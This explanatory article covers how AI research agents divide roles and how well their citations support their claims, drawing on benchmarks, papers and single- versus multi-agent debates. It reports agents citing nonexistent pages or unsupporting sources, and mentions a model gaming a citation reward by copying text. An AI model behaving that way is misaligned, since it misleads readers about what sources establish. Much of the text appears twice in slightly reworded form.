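# Dividing roles and checking sources in AI research agents

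## Research agents, their roles, and what a supported claim is

A research agent is a system built on a large language model that, with little human direction, takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Perplexity, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini offer this commercially, and there are open-source versions. A single report can draw on hundreds of pages, far more than a reader will open. Citations let the reader check a statement without redoing the research, but only if the cited page supports it, and quite often it does not. Developers disagree about how to fix this. Some have one agent check its own work, others add a second agent that reopens the sources, and still others want the system to tie each claim to a passage before it starts writing.

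The difficulty extends beyond written reports. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working systems for automated research, including some that run experiments. It found that 83% have public code, but only 38% provide the random seeds or execution logs that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run.

Most of the ideas behind today's research agents date from 2021 to 2024. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser, copy out passages as it went, and answer from those passages with references. The references were largely for the human graders, who could judge whether a passage supported a statement much more easily than whether the statement was true. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that starts instead from a finished text, generates questions about it, searches for evidence, and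 edits the text where the evidence contradicts it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke biographies into short statements of one fact each and measured the share that Wikipedia supports. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, divided the writing into stages. Their system, STORM, simulates interviews between writers with different perspectives and an expert who answers from web sources, turns the interviews into an outline, and writes the article section by section with citations. Experienced Wikipedia editors found its articles broader and better organized than those of a simpler system, but they also found invented connections between unrelated facts.

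### One question, from plan to report

Suppose a user asks how competition regulators have dealt with Amazon's marketplace. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a system that goes from question to report in a fairly typical way.

A planner, which can be an agent or a step, first splits the question into sub-questions and an outline. Here the orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks to the others, does the planning. It writes a short plan and a list of tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. For the Amazon question, one task might be to find the outcome and dates of the case at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator.

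The tasks go to researchers, agents that each search on one sub-question and return notes. Câmara and colleagues split this job between two kinds of agent. Several readers go through the retrieved pages in parallel and extract relevant snippets, and an aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report, removing duplicates and weak evidence. Every snippet carries an identifier computed from the address of its page, and the aggregator has to preserve those identifiers when merging. The orchestrator therefore receives a short text containing the identifiers, without the pages themselves.

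The orchestrator compares the mini-reports with its plan and either issues more tasks or calls the writer, the agent that composes the final text. In many systems the orchestrator is also the writer, but here a separate agent combines the mini-reports into a long draft. The system then converts the identifiers into citations and a list of references. By now the sentence about the CMA has passed from web page to snippet to mini-report to report, and a model has handled the wording each time. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) liken the process to a game of telephone in which both the information and its citation can go wrong.

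Hirsch and colleagues found much the same roles, with some variation, in the open-source systems they examined. Nvidia's AI-Q has a separate planner. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes the plan before any web search, and another agent drafts the report a chapter at a time. Agents' names are a poor guide to their roles. For example, the agent that does the researcher's job in AI-Q is named "searcher-agent" in the code. It is safer to look at what an agent receives and passes on.

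Two more components, the source registry and the critic, matter for citations. A source registry is a log, kept by ordinary code, of every source the agents retrieved. AI-Q has one, and its orchestrator can retrieve it as a numbered list of titles and addresses. Code can use such a log to remove addresses that no agent visited, but the log doesn't show whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. A critic, which is an agent that tests another agent's claims, checks for that support. Some papers call it a verifier, a reviewer or a skeptic. Câmara and colleagues list no critic among their agents. Systems also add citations at different stages. Anthropic's Research system, for instance, has a separate agent add them to the finished draft.

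### What it means for a source to support a claim

*Deep FinResearch Bench (2026)*, a test of AI-written investment research, contains the claim that the CMA accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace in February 2024 and closed its investigation. The citation leads to the CMA's case page, where the timetable lists both the decision and the closure on 3 November.

A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own. The sentence makes at least three: the CMA accepted commitments, it closed the case, and this happened in February 2024. The page supports the first two but contradicts the date. Such mixtures are common. Min and colleagues split biographies written by ChatGPT into individual facts and found an average of 4.4 per sentence, with 40% of sentences mixing supported and unsupported facts. Giving such a sentence a single verdict means either rejecting its supported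 claims or accepting its unsupported ones.

A supported claim is one that follows from the text of the source cited for it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested for support by asking whether an ordinary listener would accept the statement if it began with "according to" and the cited page. A supported claim can still be false, since a report may faithfully repeat a mistake from the page it cites. Claims can also be true but unsupported. One report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion, which other sources confirm, but cited a web address that never existed. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the agent's inputs supports, and it too can be true, either by luck or because the model learned it in training.

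Checking support at scale requires an entailment test, a judgement, usually by a model, of whether a passage establishes a claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) denotes this test by φ(passage, statement), which equals 1 if the passage establishes the statement and 0 if it does not. Gao and colleagues used a model trained specially for such judgements, while Hirsch and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini.

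Two measures use this test. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that have at least one and whose cited passages, taken together, support them (φ = 1). Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose ten sentences in a short report need a citation. Six have nine citations between them, all of which support their sentences. Two have three citations between them, none of which support their sentences, and the last two have no citations. Recall is 60%, because six of the ten sentences have supporting citations, and precision is 75%, because nine of the twelve citations support their sentences. The two figures should be reported together because each can be raised without improving the other. Deleting the three bad citations would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 60%, because the two sentences would go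 from badly cited to uncited. Attaching every page the agent has found to every sentence would raise recall but ruin precision.

Liu and colleagues count two citations as correct if neither page supports the whole sentence but together they do. For example, a sentence on the benefits of cycling might cite one page for better heart health and another for lower cholesterol. Liu and colleagues also ask for a source for every statement about the outside world, even one that seems obvious, because it may not be obvious to every reader.

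Other researchers define support differently. *DeepScholar-Bench (2025)* counts a citation as precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence, so the CMA citation would pass despite the wrong date. For recall, it also accepts support from sources cited in neighbouring sentences. Hirsch and colleagues let their judge call a statement "fully supported" when the documents cover most of its information, whereas Liu and colleagues required all of it. Two reports that each score 60% recall in different studies may therefore differ considerably in how well their sources support them.

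### How a statement can fail

The most obvious failure is a link to a page that does not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and had probably never existed. Between 5% and 18% did not open, which can include real pages that moved or disappeared after an agent read them.

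A working link can also lead to a page that is off the subject, or to one that is on the subject but does not support the sentence citing it. The CMA date is an example of the second problem. Hirsch and colleagues found another in a sentence about the accounting firm PwC, which stated that the firm was investing a billion dollars in AI and that this equals about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release confirms the investment but does not include the percentage, which came from other documents that the agent had read but not cited.

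Some statements have no citation, and they are hard to count because writers do not repeat a reference after every sentence. *DEER (2025)* points out that the support for an uncited sentence may be in an earlier sentence or even an earlier section. Its checking procedure therefore traces such a sentence back to the earlier ones it depends on and checks it against their sources.

Finally, a claim can say more than the page it cites supports. The demonstration that Gao and colleagues wrote for RARR contains a mild case. In the original text, a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes. The article retrieved as evidence gives an average of about two hours, "according to a small 2016 study". In the corrected text, the switch during sleep happens about every two hours. The number is now right, but the text omits that it is an average from a small study. When a claim draws on several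 sources and its conclusion is firmer or broader than they jointly allow, the fault is known as smoothing.

A missing citation is the only one of these failures that a reader can see without opening a source, though an earlier reference may cover the sentence, and readers can sometimes spot a source on the wrong subject from its title in the reference list. An invented address looks like any other until someone clicks on it. Readers have to read the page to find out that it doesn't contain the claim, and they can miss an overstatement if they only skim, because the topic and the numbers match.

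The presence of a citation also does little to show that a claim is supported. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones in biographies by Perplexity. Liu and colleagues had people rate answers from four search engines for helpfulness and found a correlation of −0.96 between perceived helpfulness and citation precision. They attributed this to some engines copying closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate and the answers less useful. Nakano and colleagues had already worried that WebGPT's citations would make its answers look more authoritative than they were.

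### How common failure is

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, give the clearest picture of where citations break down, because they tested the link, the subject and the factual support separately. They ran research agents on 14 models, using a pool of 130 questions from two public test sets, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A parser made of ordinary code split each report into sentences and paired the sentences with their citations. A citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it. A program then fetched the cited pages, and every pair went through three tests:

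- Link Works passes if the address returns a readable page.
- Relevant Content passes if a model judges that the page addresses the same topic as the claim.
- Fact Check passes if a model finds the claim's facts, numbers and dates supported by or consistent with the page. If the page contradicts them or lacks them, or the model is unsure, the citation fails.

The table gives the results for eight of the models. "Reports" is the share of questions for which the agent produced a report with valid citations.

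| Model | Reports | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
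| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Among the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked at least 94% of the time and pages were on the subject at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported the cited claims only 39% to 77% of the time. With GPT-5.4, practically every link opened and nearly 94% of the pages were relevant, but fewer than half of the citations confirmed what the sentence said. A quick click would therefore expose only the rarer failures. The three open-source models had trouble earlier, producing a properly cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

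I would not lean on the exact percentages, if only because newer models have since replaced these.

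## Research agents, their roles, and what a supported claim is

A research agent is a system built on a large language model that takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations, with little human direction. Perplexity, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini offer commercial versions, and open-source versions also exist. A single report can draw on hundreds of pages, many more than its reader will open. Citations let the reader check a statement without redoing the research, but only if the cited page establishes the statement, and quite often it does not. Developers disagree about how to fix this. Some have one agent check its own work, some add a separate agent that reopens the sources, and others want the system to tie each claim to a passage before it writes anything.

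The difficulty extends beyond written reports. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 24 working systems for automated research, including some that run experiments. Of these systems, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run.

Most of the ideas behind today's research agents date from 2021 to 2024. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser, copy out passages, and answer from them with references. The references were largely for the human graders, who could judge whether a passage supported a statement much more easily than whether the statement was true. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, reversed the order by starting with a finished text. Their system generates questions about the text, searches for evidence, and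 edits the text where the evidence contradicts it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, checked smaller units, breaking biographies into statements of one fact each and calculating the share that Wikipedia supports. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, divided up the writing. Their system, STORM, simulates interviews between writers with different perspectives and an expert who answers from web sources, turns the interviews into an outline, and writes the article section by section with citations. Experienced Wikipedia editors found its articles broader and better organized than those of a simpler system, but also caught it inventing connections between unrelated facts.

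### One question, from plan to report

Suppose a user asks how competition regulators have dealt with Amazon's marketplace. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a system that turns a question into a report in a fairly typical way.

A planner, which can be an agent or a step, first splits the question into sub-questions and writes an outline. Here the orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks to the others, does the planning. It writes a short plan and a list of tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. For the Amazon question, one task might be to find the outcome and dates of the case at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator.

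The tasks go to researchers, which are agents that each search on one sub-question and return notes. Câmara and colleagues split this job between two kinds of agent. Several readers go through the retrieved pages in parallel and extract relevant snippets, and an aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report, removing duplicates and weak evidence. Every snippet carries an identifier that the system computes from the page's address, and the aggregator has to preserve these identifiers when it merges the snippets. The orchestrator therefore receives a short text containing identifiers, without the pages themselves.

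The orchestrator compares the mini-reports with its plan and either issues more tasks or calls the writer, the agent that combines the mini-reports into a long report. In many systems the orchestrator is also the writer, but here they are separate agents. The system converts the identifiers into citations and a list of references. The sentence about the CMA has now passed from web page to snippet to mini-report to report, and a model has handled the wording each time. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) likens this process to a game of telephone, in which both the information and its citation can go wrong as they are passed on.

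The open-source systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined have much the same roles, with some variation. Nvidia's AI-Q has a separate planner. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes the plan before any agent has searched the web, and another agent drafts the report one chapter at a time. What an agent receives and passes on is a safer guide to its role than its name. In AI-Q's code, for example, the agent that does the researcher's job is called "searcher-agent".

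A source registry is a log in which ordinary code records every source that the agents retrieved. AI-Q has one, which its orchestrator can view as a numbered list of titles and addresses. Code can use the log to reject an address that no agent visited, but the log does not show whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. A critic, which is an agent that tests another agent's claims, makes that judgment. Some papers call it a verifier, a reviewer or a skeptic. Câmara, Slot and Zavrel's system has no critic. Systems also add citations at different points. In Anthropic's Research system, a separate agent adds them to the finished draft.

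### What it means for a source to support a claim

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, contains a sentence saying that the CMA accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace in February 2024 and closed its investigation. The sentence cites the regulator's case page, where the timetable dates both the decision and the closure to 3 November.

A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own, and the sentence makes at least three: the CMA accepted commitments, it closed the case, and this happened in February 2024. The page supports the first two and contradicts the date. Such mixtures are common. When Min and colleagues split ChatGPT's biographies into individual facts, they found an average of 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. A single verdict on such a sentence would be wrong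 about some of its claims.

A supported claim is one that follows from the text of the source cited for it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested this by asking whether an ordinary listener would accept the statement if it were prefaced with "according to" and the cited page. A claim can be true without being supported. One report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion, which other sources confirm, but cited a web address that never existed. A claim can also be supported but false, if the report accurately repeats a mistake from the page it cites. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the agent's inputs supports. It can still be true, by luck or because the model learned it in training.

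Checking support at scale requires an entailment test, in which a model usually judges whether a passage establishes a claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines φ(passage, statement) as 1 if the passage establishes the statement and 0 if it does not. Gao, Yen and colleagues used a model trained specifically for this task. Hirsch and colleagues gave written instructions to a general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini.

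Citation recall and citation precision are both based on this test. Recall is the share of statements needing a citation that have at least one and are supported by all their cited passages taken together (φ = 1). Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose a short report has ten sentences that need a citation. Two have none, six have nine citations between them that all support their sentences, and the other two have three citations that support nothing. Recall is 60%, because six of the ten sentences have citations that support them. Precision is 75%, because nine of the twelve citations support their sentences. Either figure alone is easy to game. Deleting the three bad citations would raise precision to 100% without changing recall, because the two badly cited sentences would become uncited. Attaching every page the agent has found to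 every sentence would raise recall but sharply lower precision.

Suppose a sentence on the benefits of cycling cites one page for better heart health and another for lower cholesterol. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct because the pages together support the whole sentence, although neither does alone. They also ask for a source for every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic", since what seems obvious to one reader may not to another.

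Other researchers use different criteria for support. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) counts a citation as precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence, so the CMA citation would pass despite the wrong date. The benchmark's counterpart to recall also accepts support from sources cited in neighbouring sentences. Hirsch and colleagues let their judge give the verdict "fully supported" when the documents cover most of the information in a statement, whereas Liu and colleagues required all of it. The same recall figure, such as 60%, may therefore describe quite different reports in different studies.

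### How a statement can fail

The most obvious failure is a link to a page that does not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 URLs from the answers of ten models and research agents. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and probably never existed. Between 5% and 18% did not open. A link can also be dead because a real page moved or disappeared after the agent read it.

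A working link can lead to an irrelevant page, or to a relevant page that does not support the sentence citing it, as with the CMA date. Hirsch and colleagues found another example of the second problem in a sentence stating that a billion-dollar investment in AI by the accounting firm PwC equals about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release confirms the investment but does not include the percentage, which came from other documents that the agent had read but not cited.

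Some statements have no citation at all. They are hard to count because writers do not repeat a reference after every sentence, so the support for an unmarked sentence may be in an earlier sentence or even an earlier section. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, traces such a sentence back to the earlier ones it depends on and checks it against their sources.

A claim can also be stronger than its cited page supports. The demonstration that Gao and colleagues wrote for RARR contains a mild case. In the original text, a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes. The retrieved article puts the average at about two hours, "according to a small 2016 study". The corrected text states that the switch happens about every two hours during sleep. The number now matches, but the correction omits that it is an average from a small study. Smoothing is the same fault across several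 sources, where the conclusion is firmer or broader than they jointly support.

A missing citation is the only one of these failures that a reader can always see without opening a source, though an earlier reference may cover the sentence. A page title in the reference list sometimes shows that a source is on the wrong subject. An invented address looks like a real one until someone clicks on it. The reader has to read the page to find out that it doesn't support the claim, and a reader who only skims it can miss an overstatement because the topic and the numbers match.

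The presence of a citation does little to show that a sentence is supported, either. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones in biographies by Perplexity. Liu and colleagues had people rate the helpfulness of answers from four search engines and found a correlation of −0.96 between perceived helpfulness and citation precision. They suspected that some engines copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less useful. Nakano and colleagues had already worried that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative and that people would rely too much on those answers.

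### How common failure is

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, show where citations break down, because they tested the link, the subject and the factual support separately. They ran research agents on 14 models, using a pool of 130 questions from two public test sets, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A parser made of ordinary code split each report into sentences and paired the sentences with their citations. A citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it. A program then fetched the cited pages, and every pair went through three tests:

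- Link Works passes if the address returns a readable page.
- Relevant Content passes if a model judges that the page addresses the same topic as the claim.
- Fact Check passes if a model judges that the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates or is consistent with them. If the page contradicts them or lacks them, or the model is unsure, the citation fails.

The table gives results for eight of the models. "Reports" is the share of questions for which the agent produced a report with valid citations.

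| Model | Reports | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
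| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Across the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of each model's links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links opened and nearly 94% of the pages were relevant, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the claim. Readers who only check that a link opens and the page is on topic would therefore miss most of the failures. The three open-source models had trouble earlier, producing a properly cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

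The exact percentages call for some caution, partly because newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Fact Check judges each pair of sentence and citation separately, so a sentence that two pages support only jointly fails twice. A citation that the writer meant for one sentence may also count against several others. Both rules lower the agents' scores. Sentences without citations are not counted, so Fact Check is a strict measure of precision and does not measure recall. Every figure in the "Reports" column is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered thirty questions, not 130.

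Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the agents searched by capping tool calls (single actions such as a search) at seven levels from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's Fact Check score fell from 78.6% with a cap of two calls to 45.9% at ten and 16.7% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 80.0% to 74.4% and then 57.9% at the same caps. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, which is plausible. But a longer search probably also produces a more detailed report, with more specific claims that are harder to support, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. It covers only two models, whose scores declined at very different rates.

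Other tests gave different counts. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, about 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall on 20 questions for the three systems that led the open-source ranking of DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 7.1%. In a separate run on 50 questions, AI-Q had a recall of 64.5% and a precision of 87.6%, so most of the citations it attached were good. TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's measure of overall quality.

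## The view that one agent should research, write and check

One response to these failures is to have a single agent search, read, write and check its own sentences. An agent that has opened a page itself knows what the page contains, including details that another agent's notes might leave out. Developers can also train a capable model to check claims as it goes.

### Cognition's argument

In June 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against dividing work among agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). The article describes a system that splits cloning the game Flappy Bird between two agents. One misreads its task and builds a background that looks like Super Mario. The other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third agent has to combine the two. Sending the user's request to both agents would not be enough, because its meaning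 usually depends on a longer conversation. Even agents that know the whole conversation can choose clashing visual styles, since neither sees what the other is doing.

Yan draws two principles from this: "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages", and "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". Yan argues that developers should by default rule out any design that violates them. The simplest design that satisfies both is one agent doing the whole task in a single continuous context. If the task outgrows that context, another model can compress the history into key details and decisions, though Yan warns that this is hard to get right. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares splitting tasks to a game of telephone. Hirsch and colleagues make the same comparison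 for research agents.

Much of Yan's argument about code also applies to reports. Suppose a researcher opens the CMA's case page and returns a note that the regulator accepted Amazon's commitments and closed the case, but leaves out the date given on the page. A writer that needs the date must send the researcher back, omit the date or guess, while an agent that opened the page itself can look at the timetable again. The principle about conflicting decisions applies less well, because researchers mostly read. Yan accepts helper agents that only answer a well-defined question, and gives Anthropic's Claude Code as an example. But two researchers can still make incompatible choices, such as reporting a company's revenue for different financial years.

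Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, revised the advice. Cognition now uses several agents on a task but still lets only one of them write. Another reviews the code changes that Devin proposes and finds an average of two bugs in each set, about 58% of them severe. This reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the coding agent beforehand. Yan explains that it then has to reason backwards from the code, so it questions things that the coding agent took for granted, including mistaken instructions from the user. It also starts with a short context, and models make worse decisions as their context grows. The coding agent then decides which reported bugs to fix, based on what it knows about the user's wishes.

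Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the coding agent's context and no false-alarm rate, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The revision still matters for research agents because Cognition kept the single writer but gave up the idea that the writer can be the only one to check its work.

### What a message can carry

The claim that hand-offs lose context also has a mathematical form. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M = g(C) the messages that a multi-agent system passes on. Since M depends on Y only through C, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

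I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises. It follows that the single agent's lowest achievable error is no higher than that of the multi-agent system. An agent that holds C could always write itself the same message M and then decide exactly as the receiving agent would.

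*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which covers both sides of this dispute, reports that Tran and Kiela confirmed the prediction in three model families. Their test questions required combining several facts, and both designs had the same budget of reasoning tokens.

The inequality is about what an ideal reader could extract from C, and a language model may extract much less. *PACE* (2026) notes that the argument holds in practice only if both designs get the same number of reasoning tokens and the single agent reasons equally well over longer contexts. Research agents may well fail the second condition, and the drop in supported citations that Onweller and colleagues saw with more tool calls may be an example. Ten researchers can also together read more pages than fit into one agent's context, in which case no single agent ever holds C, as the inequality assumes.

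*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a proof that the relative gain from using several agents grows with the length and breadth of a task. It also cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by making every step a separate subtask. The paper's own model compares the damage from a growing context when one agent does all the work with the loss from hand-offs when several agents split it. In that model, splitting the work among agents that each take one step is better beyond a certain task length, but only if the damage eventually exceeds the loss from one hand-off. Neither approach is therefore better in general, and the choice for research reports depends on how much is lost in their hand-offs.

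### Step-DeepResearch: learning from a team of checkers

A single agent needs to have learned how to check. StepFun's Agent Team (2025), in *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to "internalize an expert-like cognitive loop" in place of a team of agents. To produce examples of checking, however, StepFun used a team. It started from several thousand real paragraphs with existing verdicts and had five teacher agents check them. Applied to the sentence about the CMA and Amazon, the process would go roughly like this:

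1. The extract agent splits the text into points to verify, here the sentence's three claims, including the date.
2. The plan agent considers whether each point needs checking and what kind of source would settle it, here probably the regulator's own case page.
3. The verify agent searches and compares what several sources contain.
4. The replan agent summarises the findings so far and redirects the search, for example from news stories to the case timetable.
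5. The report agent marks each point as supported, refuted or doubtful and attaches the evidence. It would mark the date as refuted.

The system records the whole run. A judge model then checks whether the verdict on each point follows from the evidence, and StepFun keeps only the runs that pass. A run can still pass if it used a poor source or missed a better one, as long as its verdict matches what it found.

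StepFun made a second set of examples from questions with known answers. A strong model attempts a question, and if its answer is wrong, the system asks it to reflect on the mistake and try again, up to three times. StepFun keeps the runs that end in the right answer and deletes phrases such as "according to user hints", so that the correction looks spontaneous. A model trained on these runs sees many examples of how to recover from a mistake, but in each of them the system had detected the mistake by comparing the answer with the known one.

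Training then proceeds in three stages. The first, between pretraining and fine-tuning, teaches planning, searching, checking and report writing as separate skills, initially without tools. Fine-tuning on complete research runs combines these skills and teaches the model to put citations at important points in the text. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards reports that meet criteria written for each task. StepFun gives no credit for partly meeting a desirable criterion, because judges agreed less often on when a criterion was partly met.

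The finished system is one agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and compares new results with earlier ones. But when a tool returns a very long result, the system saves the full text to a file and puts only a summary in the agent's context. Unless the agent reopens the file, it writes from that summary, much as an orchestrator does.

On ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of 101 research tasks with criteria written by experts, Step-DeepResearch scored 61.42. Google's Gemini DeepResearch scored 63.69, and the best open model running as a single agent scored 56.17. Step-DeepResearch and Gemini tied for the top score in citation quality, at 57.0. StepFun's team takes this to mean that the insights in its reports are "fully substantiated by verifiable sources". The score cannot show that, because the judge was told to rely only on what is in the report, so a well-placed citation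 could pass even if the cited page contradicts the sentence.

No published test isolates the verification data, so its effect on citations is unknown. The closest is a comparison on 70 questions between the full model and a version that skipped the whole intermediate stage, which also included data on planning, searching and writing. Human raters preferred the full model's report 30 times and the other's 21 times, with the rest tied, a split that could easily arise by chance. They rated completeness, depth, readability and fit to the request, and verified only key conclusions and figures. StepFun's team acknowledges that noisy or fragmented evidence can still lead the agent to "plausible but unprovable" inferences. The team plans to reduce hallucinations partly by using separate planners, retrievers, verifiers and writers.

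### Rewarding supported citations

Developers can also reward a model directly for supporting its claims. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the choices behind the better answers more likely. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a model with only 8 billion parameters to write long reports with citations. Most of the reward comes from criteria that another model writes for each question and updates during training, and a smaller part comes from citations.

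To calculate the citation reward, a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each claim two scores. The support score r is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not. An uncited claim gets 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does. The relevance score p is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not, and uncited claims get 1 automatically. The claim's combined score is

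f = 2rp / (r + p),

or 0 if both scores are 0. The reward for the whole report is

0.6 × (average f) + 0.4 × (share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet).

Suppose a report makes four claims. One has full support (f = 1), one has partial support from a relevant snippet (f = 0.67), one lacks a citation it needs (f = 0), and one needs no citation (f = 1). The average is 0.67, and if every identifier is real, the reward is 0.8. The formula is fairly lenient, since a report whose citations all lead to real snippets would score 0.4 even if none of them supported its claims. Partial support also earns credit, although StepFun found judges less consistent about partly met criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts this reward for its own agents and keeps the three levels of support.

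During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and its recall from 51.6% to 71.6% on a benchmark of 100 questions about scientific literature. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was not the judge used in training, so the gains were not just a result of DR Tulu learning to score well with its training judge. OpenAI's Deep Research reached 77.4% precision and 43.1% recall on the same questions. Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed pipeline for scientific questions built on Claude Sonnet, did better than DR Tulu on both measures, with 92.4% and 81.2%.

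It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. Shao, Asai and colleagues continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. Average scores across four benchmarks were 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without. Scores were almost identical on the literature benchmark, where citation precision and recall make up half the score. In the main run, they switched the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped helping and slowed training, then switched it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. Apparently the model can maintain its citation performance for a while without the reward, but not indefinitely.

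A reward can also reinforce the wrong habit. A model could raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word. Liu and colleagues suspected some search engines of doing this. DR Tulu's changing criteria can penalise such copying once it appears in the model's answers.

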